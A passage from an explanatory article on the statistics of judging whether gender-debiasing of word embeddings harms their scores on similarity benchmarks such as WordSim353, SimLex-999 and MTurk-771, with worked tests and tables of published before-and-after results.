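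Saillenfest and Lemberger more likely used the similarity subset of WordSim353. They cite the paper by Agirre and colleagues that created it, and it has 203 pairs in the released files. If they used it, only seven pairs were missing and coverage was about 97%, but the score describes only that subset. They do not say how many pairs they lost to missing words, so the reader cannot be sure which explanation is right. Writing "196 of 203 pairs in the similarity subset" or "196 of 353 pairs" would have made this clear.

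A score on a small benchmark is imprecise even when coverage is high, because it could change with a different sample of word pairs. Low coverage makes it less precise by leaving fewer pairs. The missing pairs are also rarely a random sample: names and rare words are usually the first to be missing, so as coverage falls, the score increasingly reflects performance on common words.

### Spearman or Pearson

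Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. There is no strong reason to expect a straight line between human ratings and cosine similarities, since a step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale need not match any fixed step in cosine. Spearman is the usual choice, and the WordSim353 results page on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) wiki specifies it.

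The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation can determine whether debiasing appears to improve the score. Suppose the average human ratings in the five-pair example were 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. After debiasing, the Pearson correlation would rise from 0.86 to 0.92, while the Spearman correlation would stay at 0.90. The four lower cosines were originally bunched between 0.45 and 0.55. Projection spreads them out, which brings them closer to a straight line with the ratings but doesn't improve their order overall.

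Spearman correlation doesn't change if the cosines shift but keep the same order, however large the shifts are. It also treats a swap between two nearly equal cosines the same as a swap between two very different ones. Reporting both Pearson and Spearman is easy and shows whether a result depends on the choice of correlation. Responsibly, a Python toolkit for measuring bias, returns both, along with the share of pairs it could not score because of unknown words.

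Debiasing papers do not all use the same correlation. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (Karve, Ungar and Sedoc, 2019) reports Pearson correlations for seven lists, including WordSim353 and SimLex-999. These scores can be compared with each other, but not with the Spearman scores in most other papers. The paper's "MTurk" is the 2011 list by Radinsky and colleagues, whereas the "Mturk" in Responsibly is MTurk-771.

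### Which words the method changed

The formula above assumes that the method projects both words, but hard debiasing leaves words such as *lady* alone. If only x goes through the projection, y keeps its length of 1 and the new cosine is

c' = (c − ab) / √(1 − a²)

In the example, *nurse*–*lady* would fall to 0.36 instead of 0.40. A pair of two gendered words, like *mother*–*father*, would keep its original cosine unless a later step such as equalizing changed it. A selective method therefore leaves part of the benchmark unchanged, while the score after INLP also reflects changes to gendered pairs.

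Ravfogel and colleagues selected 22,500 words from a vocabulary of 150,000 to train and test the classifiers in INLP. According to the code page by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), they then applied the resulting projection to the entire original GloVe file. Benchmark words outside the training vocabulary therefore have debiased vectors too, and the released file can be scored on more pairs than that vocabulary covers.

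An encoder, such as the one by Kaneko and Bollegala, moves words into a new vector space, so a cosine between an encoded word and an unencoded one has no clear meaning. The researcher should encode every benchmark word or leave pairs with unencoded words out of both runs. They should compare GN-GloVe with an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same text with the same settings. Otherwise, the difference in scores also includes the effect of different training data. They should also say whether the scored GN-GloVe vectors include the dimension reserved for gender, since dropping it changes the cosines.

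When a method changes only some words, it helps to report how many benchmark pairs contain at least one of them. If a method altered words in only 20 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999, a steady score would mostly reflect the 979 pairs it left unchanged. Checking how the cosines of the 20 altered pairs changed would show more about any damage.

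## Telling a real change from noise

A benchmark's word pairs are a sample of the pairs it could have contained, and scores would vary with the sample chosen. This variation is called sampling error. Before treating a drop in score after debiasing as damage to the embeddings, a researcher needs to know how large a drop sampling error alone could produce.

### The precision of one score

A 95% confidence interval expresses the precision of a score. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation. High correlations have lopsided errors because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Weaver and Wuensch (2013), in *SPSS and SAS programs for comparing Pearson correlations and OLS regression coefficients*, describe the standard remedy, Fisher's transformation, which makes the errors almost normally distributed:

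z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a Spearman correlation r on n pairs, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give the approximate standard error of z:

SE = √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

The interval runs from z − 1.96 SE to z + 1.96 SE, and r = tanh z converts both ends back into correlations. For a score of 0.70 on all of WordSim353, z is 0.867 and SE is √(1.245/350) = 0.060. The interval runs from 0.750 to 0.984 in z, which is 0.64 to 0.75 as a correlation.

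| Pairs scored | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 999 (SimLex-999) | 0.373 | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| 771 (MTurk-771) | 0.684 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| 353 (WordSim353) | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| 196 (part of WordSim353) | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.77 |

Bonett and Wright checked the formula on 20,000 simulated samples per condition. For correlations up to 0.9, the intervals contained the true value 95.0% to 95.8% of the time. With an older formula, that rate fell to about 92% at a correlation of 0.9. The formula they checked assumes that the pairs are independent and that some order-preserving transformation would make the two variables jointly normal.

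By Bonett and Wright's calculations, a confidence interval only 0.1 wide requires 503 word pairs for a correlation of 0.70 and 1,173 for a correlation of 0.40, and SimLex-999 has only 999.

### Comparing two scores on the same pairs

A confidence interval for the difference between two scores is a better test of a change than the overlap between their separate intervals, because both versions of the embedding are scored on the same word pairs. If the list happens to contain many easy pairs, both scores are too high, and most of that error cancels in the subtraction. Suppose that debiasing lowers a WordSim353 score from 0.70 to 0.68, with intervals of 0.64 to 0.75 and 0.61 to 0.74. The drop could still be real even though these intervals overlap almost completely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automatic scores for image captions in *Do learned image captioning metrics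 generalize?* and compute intervals for the difference.

Weaver and Wuensch give the general rule:

Var(z₁ − z₂) = Var(z₁) + Var(z₂) − 2 Cov(z₁, z₂)

Comparing separate intervals ignores the covariance, which is large when debiasing changes the cosines only slightly.

Testing each score against zero doesn't show whether two scores differ. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significantly different from zero and one of 0.179 is not, but this is no evidence that the two correlations differ (García-Pérez, 2024, *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*).

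### Resampling the word pairs

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the difference directly. It imitates drawing new benchmarks by drawing from the pairs in the existing one.

1. For each pair, record the human rating, the original cosine and the debiased cosine.
2. Draw n pairs at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all. Keep each pair's three numbers together.
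3. Compute both benchmark scores on this draw and subtract the original score from the debiased one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the 95% interval for the change.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) recommend resampling partly because it does not require normally distributed data. They also describe a permutation test. Adapted to word pairs, the test puts the two sets of cosines on a common scale, swaps the original and debiased cosines for a random half of the pairs, and recomputes the difference in scores. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a larger difference than the real one. In their simulations on summaries, the permutation test detected real differences more often than the bootstrap did. But the permutation test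 only tests for a difference of zero, so the bootstrap interval is more useful for bounding the loss.

Resampling pairs covers only the choice of pairs. Some debiasing methods also depend on chance during training, as Kaneko and Bollegala's encoder does. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their learned metrics three times, and found that two runs of the same metric could differ by more than two different metrics did. A researcher can likewise repeat the debiasing with several random seeds. (Projecting out random directions gives yet another interval, for how much the score changes when the removed directions have nothing to do with gender.)

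### Tests for two correlations with the same human ratings

A formula can give a quicker answer from four numbers: the two benchmark scores r₁ and r₂, the correlation r₁₂ between the original and debiased cosines, and the number of pairs n. Steiger (1980), in *Tests for comparing elements of a correlation matrix*, reviewed tests of this kind. In the one that now bears Steiger's name, the first step is to apply Fisher's transformation to both scores. The second is to estimate the correlation c between their errors, using the average r of the two scores:

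c = [r₁₂(1 − 2r²) − ½r²(1 − 2r² − r₁₂²)] / (1 − r²)²

The last step is to divide the difference by its standard error:

Z = (z₁ − z₂) √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c)

The change is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the WordSim353 example, suppose r₁₂ is 0.98. Then c is 0.962 and Z is 2.60, so the drop from 0.70 to 0.68 is significant (p = 0.009) even though the separate intervals overlap. Williams' test, an older alternative, gives almost the same result (t = 2.62). If r₁₂ were 0.90, Z would be only 1.18 and the drop would not be significant (p = 0.24).

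The next table shows roughly how large a change must be for Steiger's test to find it significant.

| Pairs scored | Average of the two scores | Smallest significant change, r₁₂ = 0.90 | Smallest significant change, r₁₂ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.37 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 771 | 0.68 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 353 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| 196 | 0.70 | 0.044 | 0.020 |

Readers can't run the test from two published scores alone, because the result depends so much on r₁₂. This is another reason to report the correlation between the old and new cosines, especially since papers have often left out significance tests, as Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) noted in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*.

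These thresholds are approximate because Steiger's and Williams' tests were designed for Pearson correlations and normal data. For a single score of 0.70, the Spearman formula above gives a variance about 25% larger than the Pearson formula. García-Pérez simulated ten tests of this kind on normal data and found five inadvisable. None of the other five was robust to every kind of non-normal data. When a result is close to the threshold, the bootstrap is the safer choice.

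The researcher should also choose the test before seeing the results. The R package *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs all the available tests by default, including Hotelling's. In *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992) advise against Hotelling's test because it tests a different hypothesis, and they describe a case in which it almost always rejects equality even though the two correlations are equal. García-Pérez examined 27 psychology papers from 2023 that used *cocor* for this kind of comparison and found that ten did not identify the test used.

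### Why "no significant drop" does not establish preservation

A non-significant result can mean that the score hardly changed, or that the data were too imprecise to detect a change. Smaller benchmarks give less precise estimates, so they are more likely to show "no significant drop".

In *Mined Semantic Analysis*, Shalaby and Zadrozny (2015) applied Steiger's test to word-pair benchmarks when few others tested differences at all. But they describe their method as statistically equivalent to others when the test finds no significant difference. On a list of 30 noun pairs, their method scored 0.87 and a rival, NASARI, scored 0.80, with a p-value of 0.138. Zou's method, which is included in cocor, gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −0.06 to 0.24. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small advantage for NASARI to a very large one for the new method, so they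 do not show that the two are equivalent.

Choosing a debiasing method by whether its drop in score is significant can favor the more damaging method. Suppose one method barely changes the cosines (r₁₂ = 0.98) and lowers the WordSim353 score by 0.016, while another changes them a lot (r₁₂ = 0.90) and lowers it by 0.030. By the thresholds above, only the smaller drop is significant. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) similarly warn in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* that the number of rivals a metric significantly outperforms is a poor way to choose the best one, because Williams' test is more powerful when two metrics correlate strongly.

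### Setting the largest acceptable loss in advance

To show that debiasing preserved a score, a researcher has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

1. Before computing the debiased score, choose the largest acceptable loss, for example 0.02.
2. Compute the change in the score and its 90% interval. With the bootstrap, this runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the differences.
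3. If the whole interval is above −0.02, conclude that the loss is smaller than 0.02.
4. If the whole interval is below −0.02, conclude that the loss is too large. Otherwise, report that the data cannot settle the question.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because only its lower end matters for showing preservation, and a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at that end. Diedenhofen and Musch note that Zou's interval can also test a difference against a preset threshold, which cocor accepts through its null.value option.

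These invented examples use Steiger's formula, converted approximately to changes in the score:

| Benchmark | Before and after | r₁₂ | 90% interval for the change | Conclusion with a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | 0.700, 0.695 | 0.98 | −0.018 to 0.008 | Acceptable |
| WordSim353 | 0.700, 0.695 | 0.90 | −0.033 to 0.023 | Unsettled |
| MTurk-771 | 0.680, 0.670 | 0.99 | −0.016 to −0.004 | A real loss, but acceptable |
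| WordSim353 | 0.700, 0.660 | 0.98 | −0.053 to −0.027 | Too large |

The first two rows have identical scores, and neither drop is significant, but only the first is evidence of preservation. With r₁₂ at 0.90, WordSim353 could not rule out a loss of 0.02 even if the two scores were equal, because the interval would extend about 0.027 below zero. This is worth checking before relying on a small benchmark.

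The 0.02 limit is arbitrary. It is about 3% of a score of 0.70 but more than 5% of a score of 0.37, so it is looser for SimLex-999. Ideally, the limit would be based on evidence about how large a drop affects the intended application. Without such evidence, the researcher can at least state the limit in advance and report the whole interval, so that readers can apply a stricter limit if they need one.

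### Pairs that share words

The formulas and the simple bootstrap treat word pairs as independent, but benchmark pairs often share words. *Money* appears with both *cash* and *bank* in WordSim353, and the 99 random pairs in SimLex-999 reuse words from the other 900. If debiasing distorts the vector for *money*, it affects every pair that contains the word. The benchmark therefore provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would, and the intervals tend to be too narrow.

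As a rough illustration, suppose the pairs came in groups of three and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as large as with independent errors, so 353 pairs would give about the same precision as 252 independent ones.

When data fall into separate groups, the usual solution is to resample whole groups. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole images, each with all its captions. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resampled recorded sessions, keeping all eight ratings of a session together. Word pairs are harder to group because each pair belongs with other pairs containing either of its words, and chains of shared words can link much of a benchmark.

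One alternative is to draw words instead of pairs. If a draw includes *money* twice and *bank* three times, the pair *money*–*bank* counts six times. If no two pairs shared a word, this method's intervals would be about 1.7 times too wide. The simple bootstrap usually gives intervals that are too narrow, and this method usually gives ones that are too wide, so a conclusion that holds under both is fairly secure. Leaving out each word's pairs in turn also shows whether the result depends on a single word.

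### Testing several methods and benchmarks

A paper that tests five debiasing methods on three benchmarks makes 15 comparisons. If no score had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The tests are not independent, since the methods start from the same vectors and are scored on the same word pairs, but the risk is still much higher than 5%.

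The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's procedure, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare more than 30 metrics, gives the same protection against false positives and detects more real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three results are significant. With Bonferroni's correction, only the first would be.

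Acceptable-loss tests need no correction for multiple benchmarks when a researcher claims that one method preserved the scores on all three, because that claim requires every test to succeed. If the true loss on any benchmark exceeds the limit, the chance of passing that benchmark's test is at most 5%, so the chance of passing all three is also at most 5%. But a researcher who tries five methods and recommends whichever ones pass has five chances to make a false claim, and should correct for all five.

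## What debiasing papers have reported

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers who proposed debiasing methods often reported benchmark scores from before and after debiasing. Four papers tested hard debiasing, which removes a single gender direction, and in all four it changed the scores on WordSim353, MTurk-771 and SimLex-999 by less than one point (0.01 of correlation). Methods that alter more of the embedding raised some scores by five points or more and lowered none by that much.

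### The format set in 2016

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported on both bias and usefulness. To measure bias, they used the embedding to generate word pairs analogous to *she* and *he*, and asked crowd workers whether each pair reflected a stereotype. After hard debiasing, the share of the top 150 pairs that most workers found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" compared embeddings before and after debiasing on three standard tests. The correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, fell from 54.5 to 54.1 on WordSim353 and rose from 62.3 to 62.4 on RG, a list of 65 noun pairs from 1965. Accuracy on a set of analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what?") stayed at 57.0%. The paper concluded that performance does not degrade, but did not name the type of correlation or give any measure of uncertainty.

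Later papers kept this format and added more tests. Zhao and colleagues included MTurk-771, and Kaneko and Bollegala included SimLex-999 as well. Ravfogel and colleagues made the same comparison for INLP, using the similarity and relatedness subsets of WordSim353.

### Scores before and after debiasing

Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, use half-sibling regression, which subtracts from each word's vector the part that the vectors of gendered words can predict. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, train an encoder to bring words closer to their dictionary definitions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, use a causal model to decide which gender information to remove.

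All scores in this table are multiplied by 100. A dash means that the paper did not report the benchmark.

| Method and paper | Embedding | Correlation | WordSim353 | MTurk-771 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues | word2vec | Not named | 54.5 → 54.1 | – | – |
| Soft debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues | word2vec | Not named | 54.5 → 54.2 | – | – |
| Hard debiasing, Zhao and colleagues | GloVe | Spearman | 62.0 → 61.2 | 64.9 → 64.8 | – |
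| GN-GloVe, Zhao and colleagues | GloVe | Spearman | 62.0 → 62.8 | 64.9 → 66.2 | – |
| Hard debiasing, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) | GloVe | Spearman | 61.6 → 61.7 | 64.9 → 65.1 | 34.7 → 35.0 |
| GN-GloVe, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) | GloVe | Spearman | 61.6 → 62.5 | 64.9 → 66.2 | 34.7 → 37.0 |
| Gender-preserving, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) | GloVe | Spearman | 61.6 → 59.7 | 64.9 → 63.9 | 34.7 → 33.9 |
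| Gender-preserving, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) | GN-GloVe | Spearman | 62.5 → 63.2 | 66.2 → 67.9 | 37.0 → 38.4 |
| Half-sibling regression, Yang and Feng | GloVe | Spearman | 62.0 → 65.5 | 64.9 → 66.5 | 34.7 → 39.7 |
| Conceptor, Karve and colleagues | GloVe | Pearson | 73.8 → 75.2 | – | 40.8 → 45.9 |
| Conceptor, Karve and colleagues | word2vec | Pearson | 69.3 → 69.3 | – | 44.3 → 46.1 |
| Conceptor, Karve and colleagues | fastText | Pearson | 78.8 → 77.4 | – | 50.6 → 50.8 |
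| Dictionary-based, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) | GloVe | Spearman | 60.6 → 68.9 | 62.7 → 69.4 | 39.5 → 45.1 |
| Dictionary-based, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) | word2vec | Spearman | 62.4 → 60.3 | 63.1 → 63.6 | 44.7 → 46.5 |
| Dictionary-based, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) | fastText | Spearman | 64.4 → 67.0 | 67.2 → 69.9 | 44.2 → 47.3 |
| Causal inference (P-DeSIP), Ding and colleagues | GloVe | Spearman | 62.0 → 68.6 | 64.9 → 67.4 | 34.7 → 37.7 |

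Only the change within a cell is informative. Three of these papers used the same word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, yet their WordSim353 scores before debiasing were 54.5, 69.3 and 62.4. Bolukbasi and colleagues had cut the vocabulary and Karve and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which probably explains much of the difference. The GloVe rows come from vectors trained on three different corpora.

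### Hard debiasing

The largest change from hard debiasing in the table is a loss of 0.8 points on WordSim353. The projection formula predicts small changes like this when most words in a benchmark have small gender components.

The papers disagree on whether debiasing raises or lowers benchmark scores. Zhao and colleagues found that hard debiasing lowered GloVe's WordSim353 score by 0.8 points, while Kaneko and Bollegala found a gain of 0.1. Both used GloVe vectors trained on the 2017 English Wikipedia. The gap between their results is larger than either effect, so implementation details probably matter as much as the debiasing. Yang and Feng also found small gains (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points on the three benchmarks). Ding and colleagues report the same scores for hard debiasing to four decimals, so their table does not count as another confirmation.

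None of the papers tests whether these changes are larger than sampling error, or reports the correlation between the old and new cosines that Steiger's test requires. Hard debiasing barely changes most cosines, so that correlation may be very high. If it were 0.999, a change of about 0.4 points would be significant for WordSim353 scores near 62. The 0.8-point loss could then be a real but small effect of that implementation.

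### GN-GloVe

GN-GloVe, which learns gender-neutral vectors from scratch, scored higher than ordinary GloVe on all three benchmarks. The best-controlled comparison is by Zhao and colleagues, who trained both embeddings on the same Wikipedia text and found gains of 0.8 points on WordSim353 and 1.3 on MTurk-771. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing, because they also kept every number in the GN-GloVe vectors between −1 and 1 during training to avoid numerical problems.

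Kaneko and Bollegala trained their own GloVe vectors but downloaded the released GN-GloVe vectors, so their 2.3-point difference on SimLex-999 combines the effects of debiasing and separate training. The distortion is probably small, because Yang and Feng found the same difference using the GloVe and GN-GloVe files that Zhao and colleagues released.

GN-GloVe's accuracy on analogies fell from 70.8% to 68.9% on one set of questions and from 45.8% to 43.7% on another. The dictionary-based method also had mixed results with fastText. All three benchmark scores rose by more than two points, but accuracy on the same two kinds of analogy question fell by 1.4 and 3.4 points. Vectors that agree better with human ratings have therefore not necessarily improved in every respect.

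### Gender-preserving debiasing

The gender-preserving method lowered GloVe's scores by 1.9 points on WordSim353, 1.0 on MTurk-771 and 0.8 on SimLex-999. Yang and Feng ran their own evaluation of the released vectors and found almost identical drops.

Kaneko and Bollegala write that their method, applied to GloVe and to GN-GloVe, obtains "the best performance" on gender-balanced versions of all the benchmarks. Only the GN-GloVe version comes close to this, with the top score on five of six lists and the lowest on the sixth. The GloVe version scores below plain GloVe on five lists and ties on the other. Elsewhere they call the GloVe version's performance comparable to that of GloVe, which describes its losses of one or two points more fairly.

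They also included a control that the other papers lack. Their method passes every vector through an encoder, and this step alone could cause some of the loss, so they trained an encoder and decoder only to reconstruct the original vectors, without any gender penalties.

| Vectors | WordSim353 | MTurk-771 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 61.6 | 64.9 | 34.7 |
| Encoded without debiasing | 61.3 | 64.9 | 34.7 |
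| Encoded with debiasing | 59.7 | 63.9 | 33.9 |

Encoding alone lowered the score on WordSim353 by 0.3 points and did not lower it on SimLex-999 or MTurk-771, so most of the loss on these benchmarks seems to come from the gender penalties. On MEN, a list of 3,000 word pairs, encoding accounted for half of the 2.2-point loss.

The same method raised all three scores when the researchers applied it to GN-GloVe. A before-and-after result for one embedding therefore may not carry over to another.

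### Conceptors and half-sibling regression

A conceptor shrinks many directions by different amounts instead of removing one completely. Karve and colleagues collect the vectors of gendered words, including pronouns and first names, and find the directions along which these vectors are largest. In half-sibling regression, Yang and Feng use ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each neutral word's vector from the vectors of up to 446 gendered words, and then subtract the prediction.

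Algebraically, the two methods apply the same kind of map. Let s be the sum of the gendered words' squared components along one of their principal directions. Each method multiplies a word's component along that direction by

a / (a + s)

where a is a positive constant. In half-sibling regression, a is the ridge penalty, which Yang and Feng set to 60. A direction with s = 60 loses half its length, one with s = 540 loses nine-tenths, and one with s = 6 loses only about a tenth. The penalty is essential. The vectors have only 300 dimensions, so 446 gendered words can normally reproduce any vector exactly. With a = 0, the method would subtract everything and leave vectors of zeros.

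The conceptor method and half-sibling regression use different word lists and constants, and half-sibling regression leaves the gendered words themselves unchanged. But they improved GloVe's scores on similarity benchmarks by similar amounts. The conceptor raised the SimLex-999 score from 40.76 to 45.85, a gain of 5.1 points, and half-sibling regression raised it by 5.0. On SimVerb-3500, a similarity benchmark made up of verb pairs, both raised the score by about 6 points. These gains are too large to be sampling error unless the old and new cosines agree rather poorly.

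Scores did not improve for every embedding or list. With fastText, the conceptor raised the SimLex-999 score by only 0.2 points and lowered the WordSim353 score by 1.4. With GloVe, it lowered the RG score by 5.1 points, though that estimate is very imprecise because the list has only 65 pairs. Half-sibling regression raised the MTurk-771 score by 1.7 points but lowered the score on the 287-pair MTurk list by 1.4, so confusing the two lists would reverse the direction of the change.

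### Dictionary-based and causal-inference debiasing

The dictionary-based method produced the largest gains in the table, raising GloVe's scores by 8.3 points on WordSim353, 6.7 on MTurk-771 and 5.6 on SimLex-999. It needs no list of gendered words. As in the gender-preserving method, a decoder must rebuild the original vector. A second decoder must produce a vector for the word's WordNet definition, calculated as a weighted average of the vectors of the words in that definition. A third requirement pushes the encoded word away from the part of its original vector that the definition does not account for.

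Kaneko and Bollegala attribute the gains to information from the definitions. This is plausible, since the method adds knowledge about word meanings as well as removing bias. But they do not report scores for an encoder trained without definitions, as they had done in 2019, so the explanation remains untested. It also has to account for word2vec, whose WordSim353 score fell by 2.1 points under the same treatment. (Their results for a list of rare words are identical to those for RG in all six cells, which looks like a copying error.)

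Ding and colleagues point out that gendered words carry other meanings too. *Bride* and *bridegroom* are both about weddings, so subtracting everything that such words predict also removes information about weddings. Their causal-inference method instead uses differences, such as *he* minus *she*, in which the shared meaning largely cancels out. They remove the components of each word's vector along these differences, then add back a vector predicted from less frequent words, after adjusting the prediction to cancel the influence of gendered pairs like *bride* and *bridegroom*.

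This version, P-DeSIP, raised the scores by 6.6 points on WordSim353, 2.6 on MTurk-771 and 2.9 on SimLex-999. A second version, U-DeSIP, predicts the added part from adjectives and nouns that correlate with gender instead of using the list of gendered pairs. Its scores were within 0.3 points of P-DeSIP's on all three benchmarks. Ding and colleagues do not report scores for the removal step alone, so the gains could come mainly from the vectors they add back.

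### How far the pattern holds

These results suggest that removing one gender direction has little effect on the scores, and that larger changes require altering more of the space. Hard debiasing had little effect in every result on the three benchmarks. Its only change above one point was a gain of 1.1 that Kaneko and Bollegala found on the short RG list. P-DeSIP removes only a small set of directions, but it also adds a new component to each vector, so its larger changes are consistent with this pattern.

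Changing every vector does not always change the scores much. Encoding GloVe without debiasing left two of the three scores unchanged, retraining it as GN-GloVe changed the WordSim353 score by less than a point, and applying the conceptor to fastText hardly changed its SimLex-999 score.

The largest loss in the table is 2.1 points, and the largest gain is 8.3. This does not show that extensive changes to an embedding are usually harmless, because most of the rows come from researchers presenting their own methods, and a method that badly damaged the scores would have been harder to publish. The published record probably makes debiasing look safer than it would be for someone trying a new method on a new embedding.

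## Why the score can rise after debiasing

INLP raised GloVe's SimLex-999 score by 0.116, a larger gain than any in the previous section's table, although it adds nothing to the vectors. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain had little to do with gender. Projecting out random directions also raised the score, and researchers already knew that removing a few dominant directions from an embedding tends to improve its benchmark results.

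### The INLP result

Ravfogel and colleagues scored GloVe vectors before and after 35 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added mean projection, which removes a single direction.

| Benchmark | Original GloVe | After INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
| WordSim353, similarity subset | 0.695 | 0.799 | 0.690 |
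| WordSim353, relatedness subset | 0.599 | 0.698 | 0.589 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.728 | 0.691 |

The SimLex-999 gain after INLP is too large to be sampling error. It would be significant under Steiger's test even if the errors in the two scores were unrelated (Z = 3.2).

Ravfogel and colleagues called the improvement "rather surprising", since a projection can only lose information. They guessed that many word vectors have a large gender component that does not correlate with human judgments of similarity. If so, removing it would bring the cosine similarities closer to the human ratings. They left testing this to future work.

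Removing gender could plausibly raise the score, because gender components affect cosines. But to explain a gain of 0.116, gender would have to distort the cosines of many benchmark pairs. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked SimLex-999 by hand and found an explicitly gendered meaning in only 62 of the 999 pairs. This count does not refute the explanation, because neutral words can also have gender components. A better test is to remove gender in another way and see whether the scores still rise.

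### Removing gender with one direction

Mean projection provides that test. It hid gender from linear classifiers as well as INLP did, but it changed none of the four scores by more than 0.012, and both WordSim353 scores fell slightly. If gender components had been holding the scores down, mean projection should have raised them as well. (The summary table by Haghighatkhah and colleagues lists 0.373 for mean projection on SimLex-999. That is the original score, and their detailed table and text both have 0.385, so it is probably a copying error.)

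A different one-direction method gave a similar result. R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), searches for the projection that makes even the best linear classifier perform as badly as possible. On GloVe, removing one direction cut gender classification accuracy from 100% to almost 50%, which is chance level. The SimLex-999 score, here a Pearson correlation, fell from 0.399 to 0.392.

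It seems unlikely that INLP's extra rounds removed subtler gender information that removing a single direction leaves behind, because a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender after INLP, slightly better than after mean projection.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also scored the vectors after every round of INLP. The SimLex-999 score rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14 and was fairly stable before and after. By round 6, the accuracy of a classifier separating male, female and neutral words had already fallen to about 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. They conclude that the gain came after INLP had removed gender. However, a classifier for male and female words alone did not reach chance until round 14, so the gain overlaps with the last stage of gender removal, and the timing alone cannot separate the two.

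### Random projections

To separate them, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced some or all of the INLP rounds with projections along random directions. They ran each version 500 times.

| Projections | Average SimLex-999 score | Range of 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.373 | – |
| 35 random | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random | 0.478 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
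| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 | – |

Random projections alone produced 64% of INLP's gain, and random projections after mean projection produced 91%. The full INLP score is within the range of both mixed versions, so the later rounds of INLP raised the score no more than random directions would have.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues weighted the random directions by the variance of the data, so they tended to point along the directions in which word vectors differ most. Suppose one of 300 directions holds 10% of the variance and the other 299 share the rest equally. An unweighted random direction would have, on average, 1/300 of its squared length along the high-variance direction. Multiplying the random coefficients by the variances raises this average share to about 55%.

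Without the weighting, the control would have been too weak, and almost any debiasing method would have looked unusual by comparison. The cosine formula implies that removing 35 unweighted random directions out of 300 leaves a cosine the same on average and typically shifts it by no more than about 0.02.

Weighted directions also imitate INLP's later rounds better. Ravfogel and colleagues show in their proofs that the direction a classifier learns is a weighted sum of its training vectors. Once little gender information remains, the weights probably become fairly arbitrary, and an arbitrary sum of word vectors leans toward the high-variance directions.

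Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the improvement to "reducing dimensions in general", which is broader than their experiment supports. They showed that removing high-variance directions raises the SimLex-999 score, but removing directions chosen without weighting by variance might not have raised it. They ran this control only on SimLex-999, so the gains on WordSim353 and MTurk-771 have not been tested in the same way.

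The random-projection control may also have removed fewer directions than INLP did. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three classes, and such a classifier normally has one direction per class. Their 35 rounds could therefore have removed up to 105 directions, compared with 35 in the control. This might explain why the control scored lower than INLP.

Gender could still account for part of the gain. Starting with mean projection raised the average after random projections from 0.447 to 0.478, a difference of more than three times the standard deviation between runs. But even this 0.031 might not be due to gender, because the direction that mean projection removes can also contain other information.

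### Changes in nearest neighbors

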